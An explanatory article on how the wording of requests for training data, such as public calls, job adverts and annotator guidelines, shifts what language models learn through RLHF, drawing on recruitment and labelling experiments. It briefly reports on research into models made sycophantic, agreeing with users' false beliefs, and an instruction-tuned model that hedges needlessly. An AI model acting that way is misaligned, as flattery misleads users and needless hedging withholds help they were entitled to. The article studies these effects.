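# How the wording of a data solicitation shapes the values a model learns

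## How a request for data reaches a model's values

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, gets much of its manner and many of its apparent opinions from material that its developer requested. This material may come from paid workers who write or rate answers, members of the public, or other AI systems. The wording of the request often implies a value judgment. For example, PolitiFact reported that in June 2025 Elon Musk asked users of the social network X to post "things that are politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" as training material for the chatbot Grok. Such wording could affect who replies, what they post, and which posts the company uses. Any of these effects would change the training data, which can in turn change the model.

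A *solicitation* is any request for training data, such as a public call, a job advertisement, a guideline for people who rate answers, or a prompt that a developer gives to an AI system. A *loaded criterion* is a requirement in a solicitation that contains a value judgment or signals whose views are wanted. Both "harmless" and "politically incorrect" are loaded criteria. The term is not a criticism, since a developer who wants a well-behaved chatbot can hardly avoid such words. A *contributor* is anyone, paid or unpaid, who answers a solicitation. An *annotator* is a contributor who labels, rates or compares items that the developer supplies.

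### How developers train on solicited data

Training starts with text that nobody solicited, most of it from the web. The model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of this text. The result, called a base model, continues text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the methods that turn a base model into an assistant, gives the example of a base model that might follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?"

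*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the procedure that made these methods standard. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors. They trained the base model to imitate examples of good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. The contractors wrote many of these answers. Further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples is called *fine-tuning*.

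The contractors then ranked four to nine model-generated answers to each of about 33,000 more prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair records which answer the contractor preferred. These records are called *preference data*. The researchers used them to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that annotators would probably like.

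In the last step, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts. The reward model, rather than a human, scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

Wording enters this process through the advertisement, the screening test, the instructions for writing and comparing answers, and the rule for discarding work. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their labellers' preferences reflected the instructions, the fact that this was a paid job, and the identity of the people giving the instructions. They also found that their model hedged too much. For example, its answer to a question about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed was that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers had told labellers to reward epistemic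 humility, and they suspected that labellers therefore favoured answers that hedged and that the reward model learned this preference. They called for more study of how different sets of instructions affect the data and, through it, the model.

Training recipes have since grown. Tülu 3, a fully documented example that Lambert describes, used about a million instruction examples, most of them written by AI systems, then about a million preference pairs, then a round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. More recent recipes train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. AI systems now write most of the example answers. Preference data is more mixed, and leading companies still treat human judgments as a competitive asset. They buy these judgments from specialist vendors, after agreeing with the vendor on an instruction document that covers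 corner cases and priorities. Requests for data therefore still contain loaded words, though many of these words are now in prompts to AI systems.

The process is supposed to affect the model's *learned values*, meaning the stable tendencies in what it favours, refuses or condemns, as measured over many prompts. This definition concerns behaviour and leaves open whether a model holds values as a person does. *Value drift* is a measured change in learned values, either between two stages of training or between models trained on differently solicited data.

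Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured how a model's values change. They took 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and had a model answer each one five times. Another model, GPT-4o, then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The average of these probabilities over all the questions on a topic is the model's measured value on that topic, and the drift is the difference between two such averages. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them. The method seems good enough for measuring stance, although it reduces each answer to three categories and would miss a change in, say, the reasons a model gives.

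### Selection, response and filtering

The wording of a request can affect the data in three ways, and different evidence bears on each. If a guideline or call asks for "blunt but true" answers, people who like bluntness may sign up more readily than people who don't. This is a *selection effect*, in which the wording changes who answers. People who would have signed up anyway may write or prefer blunter answers than they otherwise would. This is a *response effect*, in which the wording changes how the same people answer. A reviewer who applies the criterion afterwards may also throw out polite answers and keep rude ones. This is a *filtering effect*, in which the criterion determines which answers the developer keeps.

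One expression holds all three. Let w be the wording, i a person whom the request could reach, and y an answer, which may be a written example or a judgment that one text is better than another. Then

share of y under w ∝ Σᵢ P(i) × P(i answers | w) × P(y | i, w) × P(y is kept | w)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the values of the right-hand side for all possible answers must be scaled to add up to one. P(i) is the weight of person i in the population that the request reaches. The next factor is the chance that this person responds, given the wording, and represents the selection effect. P(y | i, w) is the chance that the person, having responded, gives answer y, and represents the response effect. The last factor represents the filtering effect.

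Because the factors in the expression multiply, effects at different stages compound. If a wording doubles the odds of an answer by swaying contributors, and doubles them again because reviewers discard rival answers, it quadruples the odds overall. A person with no chance of replying adds nothing to the sum, so later filtering or weighting can't recover their views.

P(i) does not depend on the wording, w. A call on X reaches X users, and a job advertisement reaches people looking for that kind of work, however neutral the text. Attributing the whole difference between the resulting data and a national survey to loaded language therefore confuses the effect of the wording with the effect of who saw the request.

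### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a tenth of a population holds some view E. A developer wants people to compare two answers, A and B, to a contested question. Answer A is preferred by 90% of the people who hold E and 30% of everyone else.

Under a neutral call, holders of E and everyone else are equally likely to respond. Support for A among the respondents is then the same as in the population:

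0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36

Now the developer puts out a loaded call that appeals to holders of E. It draws 5% of them and 0.5% of everyone else. These are low rates, as rates for open calls tend to be, and what matters is the ratio of ten to one between them. Of every 100,000 people reached, 500 holders of E respond and 450 others. A tenth of the population now makes up 53% of the respondents, and support for A becomes

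0.53 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.3 ≈ 0.62

In this example, a minority position became the majority position because of who responded, although nobody changed their mind or lied. The ratio doesn't have to be as high as ten to one. Support for A reaches 50% once holders of E make up a third of the respondents, which takes a ratio of only 4.5 to one.

The same 62% could have come about in other ways. If the call is neutral and the sample representative, the result is still 62% if the guideline persuades some of the other 90% to judge differently, raising the share of them who choose A from 30% to 59%. It is also 62% if nobody's judgment changes but a reviewer keeps every vote for A and discards about 65% of the votes for B as off-brief. The three finished datasets could be identical. To tell these routes apart, a researcher needs evidence from outside the dataset: the respondents' views as measured separately,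 the same people's answers under another wording, or the submissions that the developer rejected.

### From the share of votes to a score

The standard reward model uses a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a score r and sets the probability that an annotator prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

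Only the gap between the scores matters, since adding the same amount to both leaves the probability where it was. Solved for the gap, with p for the share of annotators who prefer A, the formula becomes

r(A) − r(B) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The right-hand side is the log-odds that an annotator prefers A to B. It is positive when most annotators prefer A, zero when they split evenly, and negative when most prefer B.

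Training finds this gap, at least under ideal conditions. For each comparison, the reward model's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's actual choice. If g is the gap, σ(g) is the predicted probability that A wins. When a share p of annotators chose A, the average penalty is −p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(g)), and its slope in g is σ(g) − p. The average penalty is smallest where this slope is zero, which is where the predicted probability equals the observed share.

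In the invented example, the neutral call gives a gap of ln(0.36/0.64) = −0.58. The loaded call gives ln(0.62/0.38), or +0.47 when calculated from the unrounded values. The sign changes, so A now scores as the better answer instead of the worse one.

Nothing in the preference data shows that the sample is skewed. A comparison record holds a prompt, two answers and a choice, and the usual method treats the people who made the choices as interchangeable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that this method treats conflicting judgments as noisy measurements of one shared truth, when they may be evidence that people hold different values. A skewed sample is a special case of this problem. The reward model fits a 62% preference for A the same way whether it comes from the whole population or from an unrepresentative group of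 volunteers.

### From a score to behaviour

The last step turns scores into behaviour and can make a modest difference much larger. If a developer only maximised the score, the model would always give the higher-scoring answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the limiting case, in which annotators split 51% to 49%, nothing restrains the optimisation, and the trained model gives only the majority's answer.

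Developers therefore add a restraint. They maximise the average reward minus a penalty, β times a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model, meaning the fine-tuned one that RLHF starts from. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of the distance between two probability distributions.) A large β keeps the model close to where it began. Some papers use the letter for the inverse quantity, so that a large β there means a weak restraint. Lambert derives the best possible solution to this trade-off:

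new probability of y = (original probability of y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the expression for A by the expression for B removes it:

new odds of A over B = (original odds of A over B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

So training multiplies the odds by the exponential of the reward gap divided by β. Because the gap is the logarithm of the annotators' odds, this factor equals those odds raised to the power 1/β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. In the paper's example, an 80% to 20% split among annotators with β = 0.1 produces a model that gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

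The table applies this to the invented example, for an original model that was equally likely to give A or B.

| β | Odds of A multiplied by, neutral call | Odds of A multiplied by, loaded call | Model gives A, neutral call | Model gives A, loaded call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 36% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 2.6 | 24% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 0.0032 | 112 | 0.3% | 99.1% |
| 0.01 | about 10⁻²⁵ | about 3 × 10²⁰ | almost never | almost always |

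With β = 1, the model favors each answer about as often as its annotators do. If two wordings of a call for data shifted annotators' support by 26 percentage points, the two models trained on the resulting data with β = 0.1 give opposite answers nearly every time.

The loaded call in this example raises support for A above 50%, but a smaller shift would also have a large effect. If a milder call had raised support for A from 36% to only 45%, the model at β = 0.1 would give A about 12% of the time, roughly forty times as often as under the neutral call.

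Dilution matters much more, and developers seldom train on data from a single request. If the loaded request supplies a tenth of the comparisons and a neutral request supplies the rest, support for A in the pooled data is 38.6%, and the trained model gives A about 0.9% of the time, up from 0.3%. If the loaded request supplies half, the model gives A 38% of the time. A loaded request can thus have almost no effect or reverse a model's answer, depending on its share of the relevant data. Outsiders who know a request's wording but not its share can tell fairly little about its effect.

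The effect of training also depends on the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the same kind of optimisation for a different fault, the tendency of models to agree with a user's false beliefs. It proves that the change in such a behaviour depends on how much more the behaviour is rewarded and how mixed the original model's answers already were. Optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but does not create one. In the invented example with β = 0.1, an original model that gave A once in a thousand times would give it 10% of the time after training on the loaded data. One that gave A once in a million times would still give it only about once in 9,000. Preference data from a loaded call therefore has the most effect on questions where the original model's answers were already mixed.

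### Where the arithmetic may fail

The calculation assumes that each annotator has a definite preference to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is true for many value-laden questions. The calculation also assumes that the reward model recovers the annotators' split exactly, which real reward models don't do. Ouyang and colleagues found that theirs predicted the choices of the labellers it was trained on 72% of the time and those of other labellers 70% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the model could not have done much better, but a model with that average accuracy could still be far off on any single contested question.

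Halpern and colleagues show that, with many candidate answers, an ideal Bradley–Terry reward ranks each answer by how often it would beat a randomly drawn rival, which voting theorists call the Borda count. An answer's rank then depends on which rivals were in the pool as well as on who judged them. The rule favours answers that few people mind over answers that some love and others hate. A request that brings in more annotators from one camp would presumably shift that balance, though less predictably than in the two-answer example. Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model. This makes the 50% line decisive, so a rise in support for A from 36% to 62% changes the recorded winner from B to A, while a rise from 36% to 45% leaves the record unchanged.

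A more serious doubt is whether ordinary preference data affects values at all. Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning on written examples set most of a model's measured stances, often early in the run, and that later training on standard preference datasets changed them little. They attribute this to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take nearly the same stance. In the example, A and B would agree on the issue and differ in polish, so a skewed set of annotators would skew only the polish. When the researchers built a dataset whose paired answers did differ in stance, preference training changed the model's values, by amounts that depended on the algorithm. The large numbers in the table therefore apply only to comparisons in which the two answers express different values.

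The exponential formula does not describe training on written examples. If 62% of the examples gave answer A, a model that imitated them perfectly would also give A 62% of the time. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on mixtures of two groups' opinions, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On questions that the training data covered, even fine-tuning alone produced models more lopsided than the mixture. It exaggerated the imbalance more than some sequences that ended in reinforcement learning did, which is the reverse of what the idealised account would suggest. When the models reasoned before they answered, their answers followed the mixture fairly closely. On questions outside the training data, the shift went in the same direction but was smaller. These results support the predicted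 direction of the shift better than its predicted size.

To show that the wording of a particular request shaped a model, a researcher would need response rates by viewpoint under two wordings, which few developers have reason to collect, and answers from the same people under both. The researcher would also need a record of what the developer discarded, the share of the final training data that came through that request, and a comparison of the trained model with one trained on differently solicited data. Outsiders can run small experiments on most of these steps separately, but only companies have the evidence for the whole process. Lambert lists among the field's open questions whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and whether the finished models behave as those instructions specified. Companies do not publish enough about their data collection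 for outsiders to check.

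## Recruitment experiments: who answers a loaded invitation

To test for a selection effect, a researcher can publish the same invitation in two wordings and compare the people who answer. Psychologists and economists have done this for laboratory studies, surveys and jobs. The best-known example used a newspaper advertisement for a mock prison.

### Three words in a newspaper advertisement

In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo set up a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University. His team advertised for male students to join "a psychological study of prison life", chose 24 of the 75 who replied, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners. Some guards became so cruel that Zimbardo stopped the study after six days instead of the planned two weeks. Textbooks often present the Stanford Prison Experiment as evidence that a bad situation can make ordinary people behave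 cruelly, which assumes that the people who answered the advertisement were ordinary.

In 2004, Carnahan and McFarland tested this assumption in *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, published in its final version as *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007). They advertised in student newspapers at six universities in Kentucky and Tennessee. Three of the newspapers carried the Stanford text, with the pay raised from $15 to $70 a day to match inflation, and the other three carried the same text without the words "of prison life". Everyone who asked for an application form also received a questionnaire with seven personality scales. To imitate Stanford's screening, the researchers excluded 48 applicants with a personal or family history of mental illness or crime, or with repeated antisocial behaviour. That left 30 volunteers for the prison study and 61 for the study advertised without those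 words. No mock prison followed, and the researchers told the applicants so once they had enough questionnaires.

The two groups differed in the predicted direction on all seven scales. The table shows average answers per question, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column gives the gap in standard deviations, estimated from the study's t-statistics and sample sizes. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap and 0.8 a large one.

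| Trait | Prison study | Plain study | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 3.2 | 2.5 | +0.87 |
| Social dominance (approval of some groups ranking above others) | 2.6 | 2.0 | +0.72 |
| Narcissism | 3.7 | 3.3 | +0.70 |
| Machiavellianism (readiness to manipulate people) | 3.0 | 2.7 | +0.56 |
| Authoritarianism (submission to authority, harshness on its behalf) | 2.7 | 2.4 | +0.39 |
| Altruism | 2.4 | 2.6 | −0.43 |
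| Empathy | 3.4 | 3.6 | −0.44 |

The gaps in the bottom three rows are the weakest. Carnahan and McFarland used one-tailed tests, which look only for a difference in the predicted direction, and these three gaps would not be significant under the more usual two-tailed test. Most of the information about which study a person had volunteered for came from their aggression, narcissism and social dominance scores. A statistical model using only those three scores classified 80% of volunteers correctly, compared with 67% for guessing "plain study" for everyone. The model correctly identified only 16 of the 30 prison volunteers and classified the other 14 as plain-study volunteers.

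The three words also reduced the number of applicants. The two sets of universities had similar total enrolments, but the plain advertisement brought in 61 acceptable applicants within two weeks, while the prison advertisement brought in 18 over a longer period. Aggressive students may only have been less put off by the prison than gentler students were, rather than especially attracted to it. A call for offensive material could skew its contributors in the same way, by putting most people off.

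Applicants' answers alone can't show whether the prison advertisement attracted different people (selection) or changed how people answered, because someone applying to a prison study might want to seem tough. Carnahan and McFarland therefore asked 80 other students to complete the questionnaire as if they were answering the prison advertisement, and 69 as if they were answering the plain one. These two groups did not differ on any scale. Both claimed more altruism than a third group, who filled in the questionnaire with no application in mind, so people seem to flatter themselves when they apply, but the prison wording didn't change how they did it. This favours selection as the explanation but isn't conclusive, since these students had nothing at stake and about two-thirds of them were women.

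Thirty volunteers is a small sample, and the wording was randomized only once across the six campuses. The researchers formed two matched sets of three universities and randomly assigned one wording to each set, so any existing difference between the sets would look like an effect of the wording. The timing also differed. When the prison advertisement drew too few replies, the researchers placed it, about a month after the start, at two universities where the plain one had already run. Students there who wanted any paid study had therefore already had a chance to apply for one. Twelve of the 30 prison volunteers came from these two campuses. They did not differ significantly from the other 18, but a comparison of groups this small would miss even a fairly large difference about half the time.

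### The dispute with Zimbardo

Zimbardo and Craig Haney, who had worked on the original experiment, replied in 2009, objecting mainly to how Carnahan and McFarland interpreted the Stanford results. McGreal (2013) reports in *The Forgotten Role of Individual Differences in the Stanford Prison Experiment* that they complained of "persistent dispositionalism", the habit of blaming people's traits for what their circumstances cause. They argued that the 1971 participants had scored in the normal range on personality tests, that guards' and prisoners' scores had not differed, and that the scores had not predicted who behaved badly.

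McGreal finds the last point especially weak. With 21 participants, the study had less than a 9% chance of detecting a medium-sized link between personality and behaviour, so its failure to find one means little. The first point is open to doubt too. Carnahan and McFarland calculated that the Stanford participants averaged about 4.57 on an old test of authoritarianism. The average was 3.78 among the 2,099 people used to develop the test and 4.73 among a group of San Quentin inmates. Haney and Zimbardo replied that the difference from the norm was fairly small.

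McFarland and Carnahan (2009), in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*, answered that the Stanford experiment, as a model of the power of situations, neglects two earlier steps, in which people choose situations and others select them to take part. Zimbardo (2018), in *Philip Zimbardo's Response to Recent Criticisms of the Stanford Prison Experiment*, did not return to the advertisement study, but did cite a 1979 Australian prison simulation whose researchers concluded that hostility came mainly from how a prison was run and much less from the personalities of the people in it.

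Most of this argument is about why the guards were cruel. Even if Zimbardo is right about that, the words "of prison life" could still have changed who applied. Only the effect on who applied matters for a data solicitation, and the main reasons to doubt that effect are the small sample and the single random draw.

### Milder wordings

Other research makes the general finding more plausible. Carnahan and McFarland list about ten earlier studies in which people volunteered for whatever suited their personalities. For example, thrill-seekers signed up more often than others for studies that sounded exciting, and conservative students were less inclined to join studies that seemed to call for openness to new experience.

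Vaughan-Johnston, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024), in *Recruitment Strategies Bias Sampling and Shape Replicability*, tested wordings much less loaded than "prison". They first asked 243 students to rate the appeal of 16 imaginary studies from 1 to 9. Mentioning cash raised the rating by about 0.6 points among students who cared little about interesting experiences and by 0.2 points among those who cared a lot.

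The researchers then recruited 376 students with two real advertisements, because finding a study appealing is different from taking part in it. One advertisement stressed course credit and a cash draw, and the other stressed a satisfying experience and the value of the student's contribution. The two groups differed on only one of six overlapping measures of motivation. Students who answered the reward advertisement cared more about outdoing other people, by 0.24 standard deviations. With six measures, a single difference could well be due to chance. The students also completed the measures after reading the advertisement, so its wording may have influenced their answers as well as their decision to take part.

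The same research gives some evidence that recruitment wording can change a study's findings. In this experiment and a third one, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues repeated six published studies on volunteers recruited with different wordings, and the wording affected the results of two. One of these was about how people judge a rich person who spends money on luxuries or gives it to charity, which is fairly close to the kind of moral question an annotator might face.

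None of these studies has information about the people who saw the invitation and ignored it. Survey researchers can sometimes get that information. In 2004 Robert Groves, Stanley Presser and Sarah Dipko published a telephone experiment that drew on lists of people whose interests were easy to guess, such as teachers, new parents, older people and political donors. The lists included both those who refused and those who agreed, so the researchers could compare cooperation rates. People cooperated more often when the topic matched their likely interests, as when a teacher got a call about schools.

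Groves had helped develop the theory behind that experiment, which is that each feature of a request matters more to some people than to others, and has more influence when the request draws attention to it. The theory implies that pay should weaken the effect of the topic, because it gives uninterested people a reason to say yes. This would fit the finding that the prison volunteers looked like everyone else. The theory also suggests that a loaded call to unpaid volunteers should skew who responds more than the same words in a well-paid job advertisement.

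### How large a skew these gaps imply

In the previous section's invented example, a tenth of the population held view E, but 53% of those who answered a loaded call did. The experiments give a rough idea of whether such a skew is realistic. Suppose that the people who hold E are the tenth who score highest on some trait, that scores follow a bell curve, and that a loaded wording raises the respondents' average by one of the measured gaps without changing the spread. The table shows the result and its effect on the later steps of the example. Its last column assumes training with β = 0.1 on an original model that gave answers A and B equally often.

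| Shift in the respondents' average | Holders of E among respondents | Annotators who prefer A | Trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 36% | 0.3% |
| 0.24 (reward advertisement, competitiveness) | 15% | 39% | 1.1% |
| 0.70 (prison advertisement, narcissism) | 28% | 47% | 22% |
| 0.87 (prison advertisement, aggression) | 34% | 50.4% | 54% |

None of these shifts comes near 53%. The reward advertisement would have made little difference, while the largest gap in the prison study would have been just enough to turn a minority answer into a majority one. The larger figures are probably too high, because small studies that find an effect tend to overstate it. A political slogan might divide people more sharply than the word "prison" does, but these experiments don't test that.

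### Career or community: health workers in Zambia

A much larger experiment complicates the conclusion, easily drawn from the prison study, that a self-interested or aggressive framing attracts worse people who then do worse work. In 2010 the Zambian government created a new paid post, community health assistant, and set out to hire two for each of 167 rural communities. For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) arranged for different districts to receive different recruitment posters. One version read, "Want to serve your community?" and named local health staff as future colleagues. The other advertised a chance to "gain skills and boost your career" and named medical experts as colleagues. The requirements for applicants were the same.

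Ministry officials worried that the career poster would attract ambitious people with little concern for their neighbours. On average, applicants in the career districts were more talented but less prosocial, meaning less concerned with other people's welfare. But the most talented applicants were just as prosocial under either poster, and selection panels tended to hire them, so the career districts ended up with health workers who were more able and equally caring.

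Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is based on the other jobs applicants could get. Very capable people can usually earn more elsewhere than in a village health post, so those who apply anyway probably care a good deal about the work. Mentioning a career attracts more of these people, but also less capable applicants who mainly want to get ahead. A panel that hires for talent takes the first group and rejects the second. If the panels had chosen at random, the officials' fear might have come true.

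Workers recruited with the career poster later made 29% more household visits than the other recruits and held twice as many community meetings. In their areas, 30% more women gave birth at health centres, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower. These differences could have arisen because the hope of promotion made them work harder. To rule that out, the researchers gave all recruits the same information about careers as soon as they joined, and all of them trained together for a year. The two groups expected different career benefits before the training but similar ones after it. The differences in results therefore came mostly from who had applied and who had been hired.

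Both posters were loaded, so the experiment can't show how either would compare with a neutral one. But it does show that an invitation's effect depends on what the recruiter does with the replies. A developer who accepts every contribution to an open call gets data that reflects the average respondent. One who tests applicants and keeps the top scorers may get a group whose values depend little on the wording, but only if skill and values are related in a way that allows this, as they were in Zambia. Quality is also harder to judge in annotation. Researchers can count household visits and weigh children, but no comparable measure shows whether an annotator's preference on a contested moral question is a good one.

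### What carries over to data work

Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner ran the experiment closest to AI data work, published in 2013. They recruited about 2,500 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where workers pick small paid tasks, to mark objects in medical images. They told one group that it was labelling tumour cells to help medical researchers, told a second nothing about the purpose, and told a third that its labels would be thrown away. Workers who were told they were helping medical research were more likely to take part and labelled more images, with no clear change in accuracy. Those who were told their labels would be thrown away were less accurate.

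So a statement of purpose can affect how many people take a labelling job and how they do it, even when the job is paid. But Chandler and Kapelner measured effort, and marking cells involves few value judgments. Their results don't show whether the cause attracted workers with different opinions from those who would have come anyway.

How far the other findings apply depends on how much choice contributors have. Members of the public who see an open call decide whether to answer it, like students reading a newspaper advertisement, and usually have no pay to consider. Paid annotators often choose among tasks, so the title and description of each task act as a further invitation. A worker who hates reading abuse can skip a task that mentions "toxic comments" and take one about shopping receipts. Where a company assigns the tasks, workers select themselves when they apply for the job and again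 when they decide whether to stay. A loaded word that first appears in the guideline can make people quit, but it cannot have affected who applied.

The wording of an invitation may also select for opinions that seem unrelated to it. The prison advertisement did not mention religion, yet the students who answered it were more likely than the others to disagree that people should pay less attention to the Bible. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether society must crack down harder on troublemakers, though a difference there would seem more natural. With so few volunteers and so many questions, either result could be chance. But attitudes tend to cluster, so a developer who asks for bluntness might also get contributors with unusual views on religion or crime, and wouldn't know unless it asked them.

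## Labelling experiments: asking for a fact or for a judgment

The questions annotators are asked can affect the labels even if the invitation had no effect on who signed up. A company that wants to remove abusive comments could ask annotators whether a comment contains obscene language. It could also tell them that its forum bans obscene language and ask whether the comment breaks the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that annotators answer these two questions differently, even though a comment breaks the rule if and only if it contains obscene language, and that models trained on the two sets of answers behave differently.

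### Four invented codes

The researchers wrote four short codes of conduct, each listing three features, and an item with any of these features broke the code. They avoided features that depend on someone's intentions or on expert knowledge, but included some that are a matter of degree, such as whether a dog is large. The table's last column shows how much more often, on average, items counted as violations when annotators answered factual questions than when they judged the rule directly.

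| Code | An item breaks the code if it... | Extra violations under the factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, for an office or school | shows a lot of skin, has text or pictures on it, or includes short shorts or a short skirt | under 8 points |
| Meal, for a school | is high in sugar, has a lot of fried food, or lacks a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Pet, for an apartment building | shows a dog that is large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking | 15 to 20 points |
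| Comment, for an online forum | is negative about race, religion or another sensitive trait, makes a threat, or uses obscene language | under 8 points |

For each code, the researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled every item under each wording. In the factual condition, annotators said whether each of the three features was present, without knowing that a rule existed. The researchers then applied the rule by counting a yes to any feature as a violation. In the judgment condition, annotators read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer.

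The factual questions led to more violation labels in all four settings. Balagopalan and colleagues also report average absolute gaps, which count differences in either direction. These were about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and pets. Absolute gaps overstate the effect, because small groups differ by chance. If half of all possible annotators would call an item a violation under either wording, two random groups of 20 would still differ by about 13 points on average. The figures in the table are a better guide, because chance differences mostly cancel out in them.

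The share of individual items with significantly different labels ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. Among meals on which the factual annotators often disagreed, it was 63%. The test can flag up to 5% of items when no real difference exists, so the result for comments doesn't show that any particular comment got different labels. The test can also miss real differences, because with 20 labels on each side a borderline item needs a gap of roughly 30 percentage points to count as significant. The effect on comments is visible only in the average over all 2,000. This matters because comments are the setting most like the text that chatbot developers ask people to rate.

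The researchers also picked items in which at least one feature could arguably be present. A random sample of office outfits would include more clear cases and probably show a smaller gap.

### Who did the labelling

The 3,373 annotators were Mechanical Turk workers living in the United States or Canada. The researchers released the tasks in batches, one condition after another, and did not let anyone label the same items under more than one condition. This design is weaker than random assignment because workers who dislike passing judgment might have skipped the judgment task. The gap between conditions could then partly reflect who took each task, not only how the task was worded. The researchers knew the age and gender of only some workers, but the gap remained when they controlled for both.

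Their main tests treat items as the units of evidence, although the results also depend on which workers gave the labels. About 250 workers supplied each set of meal labels, averaging some 160 items each, so a few very strict workers could have shifted thousands of labels. It is unlikely, though, that chance put the stricter workers in the factual condition in all four settings.

### Context, order and "compliance"

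Annotators who know the rule also know the setting, and a skirt that seems short in an office may not seem short at a party. To test whether this explained the gap, Balagopalan and colleagues ran a third condition that asked the same factual questions but mentioned the setting. Annotators learned, for example, that the purpose was to see whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting" or whether a comment was "respectful".

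The labels still differed from the direct judgments in all four settings. For meals and pets, the added context did not significantly change the factual labels. For comments, it increased the disagreement with the direct judgments, raising the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%. "Respectful" is a loaded criterion, and adding it to a factual question apparently moved people's answers further from their judgments about the rule.

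The order of the questions was another possible cause. In a classic experiment by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan, jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant committed the crime. The annotators in the judgment condition gave their verdict first and their reasons second, so the researchers reversed the order for a sample of items. The verdicts did not change significantly. (Order does matter in some hate-speech labelling, as the next section explains.)

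In a further check, the researchers asked whether an item *complied* with the code rather than violated it, which reversed the meaning of a yes. This could have mattered because people often react differently to positive and negative versions of the same choice, and some tend to say yes to any question. But again the verdicts did not change significantly. Both checks used only part of the data, so they could have missed a small effect, though probably not one of 15 to 20 points.

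Some of the gap might also come from how the factual labels were combined. Annotators in the factual condition answered three questions about each item, and a yes to any of them counted as a violation. If people say yes by mistake 10% of the time, and their mistakes on the three questions are independent, 27% of harmless items will count as violations, compared with 10% for a single question about the rule. Two results suggest that this is not the main cause. When each feature was considered separately, annotators in the factual condition were more likely to see 11 of the 12. Annotators who went through all three features before giving a verdict were also no harsher than those who gave the verdict first.

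### From labels to classifiers

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained classifiers, models that only sort items into categories. They fine-tuned one version of existing image and text models on the factual labels and another on the direct judgments. They tested both versions on items that neither had seen, using people's direct judgments as the correct answers.

The versions trained on factual labels were less accurate and made more false accusations in all four settings. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to a larger model improved accuracy by about 2%, while training the small model on direct judgments improved it by 5.5%. Results for comments varied a good deal between training runs, so that comparison is rough.

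Part of the accuracy result follows from the design, because a model trained on direct judgments has an advantage in a test that treats direct judgments as correct. A developer who considered the factual answers more objective could treat those as correct instead and conclude that the model trained on judgments was too lenient. The researchers argue that a system meant to automate human verdicts should reproduce the verdicts people actually give. Under either standard, the wording of the question changed how often the trained model accused someone of breaking a rule.

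Few studies test how a difference in wording affects a model's behaviour, because that requires two full sets of labels for the same items and two trained models. Here the items and the training procedure stayed the same, so the question is by far the most likely cause of the difference between the models.

A classifier's harshness is still a limited guide to the values a chatbot learns. The classifier applied one rule to the kind of item it had trained on, and all its fine-tuning labels came from a single wording. A chatbot's training data comes from many requests, so any one wording has less influence. A chatbot also faces questions its annotators never saw, and its judgments depend on how a user describes the situation. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 language models on moral dilemmas in which one option broke a rule. In the basic versions, 19 of the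 models leaned towards keeping the rule. When the researchers added details about consequences, emotions or relationships, most models shifted towards breaking it, so a single rate of false accusations would not describe such a model well.

### Why a judgment might be more lenient

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgment could harm someone. Wrongly calling a skirt short is only a bad description, but wrongly saying that it breaks the dress code may get its owner into trouble.

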